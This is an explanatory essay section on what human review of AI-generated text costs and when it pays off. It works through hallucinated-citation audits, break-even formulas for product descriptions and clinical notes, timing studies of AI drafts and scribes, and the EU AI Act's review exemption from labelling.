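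Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four repositories, which cover many fields besides medicine, and estimated that 2025 alone produced 146,932 invented citations. That is more than 30 times the total that Topaz's team found across several years, and Yin calls the estimate conservative. The two audits covered different papers and probably used different standards for what counts as invented. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report at least 100 invented citations in 4,841 papers that a leading AI conference had accepted after peer review. GPTZero sells the tool that found them, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but anyone can check whether the citations exist.

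Errors in references depend on how a tool produces them as well as on the model. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from AI tools built for academic searches. These tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. They still make small mistakes in the details of a reference and, as on Wikipedia, cite real papers for claims the papers don't support.

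Publishers' defences still concentrate on the older problem of invented references. The preprint server arXiv now bans authors for a year if a paper contains them or shows other clear signs of unchecked AI output. A paper that cites a real source for something the source doesn't contain shows no such sign, so someone has to read the source to find the error.

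## What checking costs

Generating a short text costs a fraction of a cent, but having someone compare it with its source can cost a hundred times as much. Whether the review is worth paying for depends on how often the reviewer finds errors and how much damage those errors would have done.

### The cost of each published text

Let *g* be the cost of generating a draft, *c* the cost of the automatic checks, *s* the share of drafts that people read, *h* the cost of one human review and *a* the acceptance rate after all checks. Then:

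```
cost per published text = (g + c + s × h) / a
```

The division by *a* is there because the organisation pays for every draft but publishes only some of them. Suppose a kettle description costs 0.2 cents to generate and 0.1 cents to check automatically. A reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each draft, so *h* is $0.50. If 90% of drafts get through, the costs are:

| Share of drafts that people read | Cost per published text |
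|---|---|
| None | 0.3 cents |
| One in ten | 5.9 cents |
| All | 55.9 cents |

These prices are invented, but human time would be the largest cost of a short text at almost any plausible prices. Even if people read only one draft in a hundred, their time would cost more than the generation and automatic checks combined. Choosing better which drafts people read can therefore save much more than switching to a cheaper model.

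Careless reviewing reduces *h* and raises *a*, so it appears as a saving in the formula. To correct for this, the organisation has to put a price on the errors it publishes.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *L* be the average loss from publishing a faulty text and *V* the value lost when the reviewer stops a sound one. With the faulty share *p*, catch rate *r* and false rejection rate *f* from the earlier formula, reviewing one draft prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. It costs *h* plus the expected value of sound text lost, so review pays when:

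```
p × r × L > h + (1 − p) × f × V
```

We estimated earlier that 4.9% of drafts for Amazon's advertisements are faulty and that a reviewer catches 40% of those. A reviewer therefore stops about two faulty texts per hundred drafts (4.9% × 40% = 1.96%). If each review costs $0.50, and ignoring false rejections for now, review pays only if an error costs more than about $25.50 ($0.50 / 0.0196). At that loss, publishing a draft unreviewed costs $1.25 in expected errors. Reviewing it first costs the same in total, with $0.75 in expected errors and $0.50 for the review.

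The catch rate in that example is very uncertain, but this matters less because an organisation can measure the product *p* × *r* directly. The product is the share of all drafts that reviewers correctly reject, so re-checking the rejected drafts is enough to measure it, without knowing how many errors reviewers miss.

False rejections slightly raise the break-even loss. Amazon's reviewers wrongly rejected about 0.8% of all texts. If each wrongly rejected text were worth $10, the break-even loss would rise to about $30.

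*L* is harder to estimate. It has to be the average loss from the errors that reviewers catch, and those may be the least costly ones, since people notice bad grammar more easily than a missing warranty condition. Only 14% of the rejections in Amazon's study were for exaggerated claims. If only those errors cost money, and reviewers were as accurate on them as on the rest, each would have to cost about $180 for review to pay for itself.

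Here is what happens to the basic example when the loss changes. Reviewing 1,000 drafts costs $500 and stops about 20 faulty ones. The losses are invented:

| Error | Loss if published | Loss prevented per 1,000 drafts | Gain or loss from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy sentence about a kettle | $1 | $20 | −$480 |
| Wrong capacity, leading to two returns | $30 | $588 | +$88 |
| Wrong capacity on a best seller | $1,000 | $19,600 | +$19,100 |

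Review can therefore be worth its cost for some of a shop's products and not for others. The loss from an error grows with the number of customers who rely on the description, but the cost of review doesn't. If an error costs an average of 10 cents per kettle sold, review saves money on any model that sells more than about 255 units.

A hospital's reviewers are much more expensive. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which costs $9 at an assumed $120 an hour. In the UC Davis pilot, 5.3% of drafts contained an error that a physician rated as potentially serious. If physicians catch a third of these, as they did with the faulty replies to patients, review saves money when a serious error costs more than about $510 on average. That is 20 times the shop's figure, but the average cost at a hospital could easily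 be higher. If one such error in 200 caused harm costing $200,000, the average would be $1,000.

The share of faulty texts and the loss per faulty text have to refer to the same errors. Biro (2025) reports errors of some kind in 31 of 44 notes (70%) drafted by two AI scribes. Multiplying that 70% by the loss from a serious error would greatly overstate the value of review, because many of those errors were presumably minor.

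As models improve, review is worth its cost for fewer texts. If only 0.5% of the shop's drafts were faulty and reviewers still caught 40% of them, a published fault would have to cost the shop $250, rather than $25.50, for review to break even. An automatic check before review also raises the break-even point, because it leaves fewer faulty drafts for reviewers to catch. Reviewing only the drafts most likely to be faulty lowers it. If 20% of drafts that mention a warranty are faulty, reviewing only those breaks even when a published fault costs $6.25.

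Extra reviewing time should be judged by the extra errors it catches. Suppose reviewing each draft for a full minute instead of 30 seconds raises the catch rate from 40% to 60%. The second 30 seconds catches another 20% of faulty drafts, so it pays for itself only if an error costs more than $51. If errors cost $40 each, the shop should stick to 30 seconds, even though the average break-even for the full minute is $34.

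### Costs that are easy to leave out

If the shop replaces every rejected draft, the formula already covers most of the cost of discarding text, because it includes the cost of the replacement. If nobody replaces the draft, the shop loses whatever the description would have earned. This loss matters most for automatic checks, which cost almost nothing to run but reject many sound texts. Amazon's checker reportedly brought a 200-fold saving, but it discarded about seven texts that reviewers had accepted for each one they had rejected. That ratio is acceptable for advertisements that a model can replace for a fraction of a cent, but not for specialist articles.

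Automatic processing adds little delay. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a small trial in primary care, producing the draft note took 6.6% of the length of the consultation and revising it took 15.2%, or about one minute and a little over two for a 15-minute appointment. The longer wait is usually for a reviewer to become available. Suppose a new kettle earns $40 a day and sells 10% less without a description. A one-day wait then costs $4, eight times as much as the review itself. If the price or warranty changes while the draft is waiting, someone has to check it again.

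A Dutch university hospital had a team of medical and technical experts write the prompts for AI-drafted replies to patients. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team went through three to six versions for each of four kinds of message and tested every version on at least 20 old messages, for a total of at least 240 test drafts. Six physicians then tried out the final version for three months. In the 16 weeks after the launch, clinicians sent 919 replies and kept a meaningful part of the draft in only 227.

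The study gives no price for this work. If it had cost $10,000, that would be $44 for each draft that clinicians used. Spread over a million product descriptions, the same sum would be one cent each. The work also continues after launch, because new products need new rules and a new version of a model judge can shift all its scores.

**Training.** The Dutch clinicians had to complete an online course before they could use the drafts. In a Hawaiian pilot of an AI scribe, clinicians attended a training session and then had a month to get used to the software. The researchers left that month out of their measurements, which is reasonable for measuring the long-term effect but omits the staff time an organisation loses during the slow first month.

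**Audits.** O'Kane and colleagues recommend that clinics record how long editing takes and log the errors that get past the clinician. Finding those errors means re-checking published texts, more slowly than the first reviewer did. To conclude that the error rate is below about 1%, a publisher needs to re-check 300 texts and find no errors. At five minutes per text and $60 an hour, that costs $1,500. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free texts and costs $15,000. A publisher of 10,000 texts needs about as large a sample as a publisher of a million, so audits are much more expensive per published text for small publishers.

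### How long people take

When a clinician would have to write a note or reply anyway, editing a draft should be compared with writing from scratch. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured this in 2024 using hospital computer logs. Clinicians saw the patient's message with a GPT-4 draft and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. They chose the draft for 58% of replies, but in more than half of those cases they replaced nearly all of it.

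| Median time in seconds | Blank page | Draft, at least a tenth kept | Draft, less than a tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| Writing | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total | 157 | 153 | 171 |

A usable draft saved 14 seconds of writing but came with 19 more seconds of reading. The difference in total time was four seconds, which could easily be chance. (Medians of the parts don't add up to the median of the total.) The clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each column may have differed in difficulty. Replies based on a draft were longer, with a median of 54 words instead of 34. Patients may appreciate the extra detail, but it took up some of the time the draft could have saved.

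Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. Clinicians who had the drafts in their live systems used between 12% and 36% of them. In one of these trials, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another, access to drafts increased reading time and did not change reply time. Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4 and older models. Better drafts should need less rewriting, but a clinician still has to read them.

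AI scribes save more time, probably because a clinical note takes longer to write than a short message. The largest study, published in JAMA, covered five American hospitals and 8,581 clinicians, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that adopters spent 16 minutes (10%) less per day on documentation. Their total time in the electronic health record fell by only 13 minutes (3%), so some of the saving seems to have gone into other work in the record. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* adds that work outside normal hours did not change significantly. At least 780 of the adopters used the scribe for fewer than half of their notes, so regular users may have saved more.

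The time saved can also shrink when researchers measure the whole job. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation, documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of appointment time, but appointments were not significantly shorter. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that doctors spent 73 seconds less per patient on notes during the shift and 9 seconds more after it. They still clearly saved time overall, but measuring only during the shift would have overstated the saving.

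Estimates based on reading speed are less reliable than timings. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 248 AI-drafted notes would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds per note. But the doctors also added 18,140 words to those notes, and typing them at the study's assumed speed of 52 words a minute would take another 84 seconds per note. The total is just over two minutes, less than half of the 4.5 minutes in the simulations. The notes were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but reading and typing speeds leave out the time a reviewer needs to remember, compare and decide. (The doctors deleted only 2,274 words, which suggests that they mostly repaired omissions.)

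The 30 seconds in the shop example has the same weakness. That is enough time to read about 120 words, but hardly enough to compare them with a product record.

Outside medicine, the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers spent about 20 minutes on each. At $60 an hour, that would be $20 per answer, for no gain in average accuracy. Wiki Education's review of 178 articles, which took about half its staff a month, found many more problems. Unlike the freelancers, its staff had citations to follow, so time spent checking seems to achieve more when the text comes with its sources.

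### Time saved and relief felt

Clinicians often feel that AI has saved them much more time than the logs show. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) draws on both clinicians' own reports and logs from the Hawaiian pilot, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Among 79 clinicians, the number who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 25 to 6. Their average rating of time pressure fell by 58%.

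According to their logs, the 45 heaviest users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, a 21% reduction. Their recorded work outside hours fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, from 27 to 24, or 18 minutes over a five-day week, and this change could be due to chance. The gap between the survey and the logs is more surprising because the survey covered everyone, while the logs covered only the heavy users, who should have saved the most.

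Clinicians can feel relief even when AI saves them no time. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing one, and a clinician who no longer has to memorise the conversation can pay more attention to the patient. One of the trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed found that clinicians felt less burdened and less exhausted although they spent as long on messages as before. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found inconsistent time savings and perceived relief. In Hawaii, however, the fall in reported burnout was not statistically significant. A hospital might reasonably pay for that relief, particularly if it helps to keep staff, but it shouldn't count it as hours saved in its budget.

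Authors' financial interests may also affect the time savings that studies report. O'Kane and colleagues found that results on time savings were more consistently favourable in studies whose authors declared financial ties to the product.

A bigger problem is that a log doesn't show whether a clinician checked a draft efficiently or didn't check it at all. The clinician who signs every draft unread will save the most time, so a saving of 13 minutes a day means little unless clinicians still caught the same share of errors. In Hawaii, clinicians made no edits to 21% of the notes they rated, and there is no way to tell how many of those needed none. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six prominent evaluations of AI scribes in real clinics. Five measured efficiency, but none systematically compared the AI's notes with notes written by people.

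### How EU law changes the calculation

In the European Union, human review can also spare a publisher from labelling a text as AI-generated. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, including to texts generated earlier but published on or after that date. A later deadline, 2 December, covered only the machine-readable marks that providers of existing AI systems must add to their output.

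The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), reviewers must have relevant knowledge and deliberately examine the substance of the text, and they must at least check the facts. A spell-check, an automated review or a quick approval is not enough. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the final approval, the exception no longer applies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

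Most of the texts in the earlier examples fall outside this rule. Clinical notes and replies to patients are private, so they don't count as published. Advertisements and product descriptions are also usually exempt, but the Commission does not exempt claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The kettle's safety note could conceivably bring its description within the rule. News articles, public health advice and listed companies' reports to investors are clearly covered.

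A publisher that neither labels nor properly reviews such a text risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories of a voluntary code of practice commit to having a review policy and someone with editorial responsibility, and media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

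The law does not make review compulsory, because a publisher can simply add the label. But if readers avoid labelled articles, review has a second benefit. Call the value of publishing without a label *D*. Review then pays when:

```
p × r × L + D > h + (1 − p) × f × V
```

Suppose that fact-checking an article takes 20 minutes and costs $20, that 10% of drafts are faulty and that the reviewer catches half of them. Again ignoring false rejections, review pays without the law if an error costs more than $400. With the law, review also lets the publisher avoid the label. If the label would cost $15 in lost readership, the threshold falls to $100. If it would cost more than $20, review pays for itself even if the reviewer never finds an error. The exception depends on how the publisher reviews its articles, and the publisher doesn't have to show how many errors it catches.
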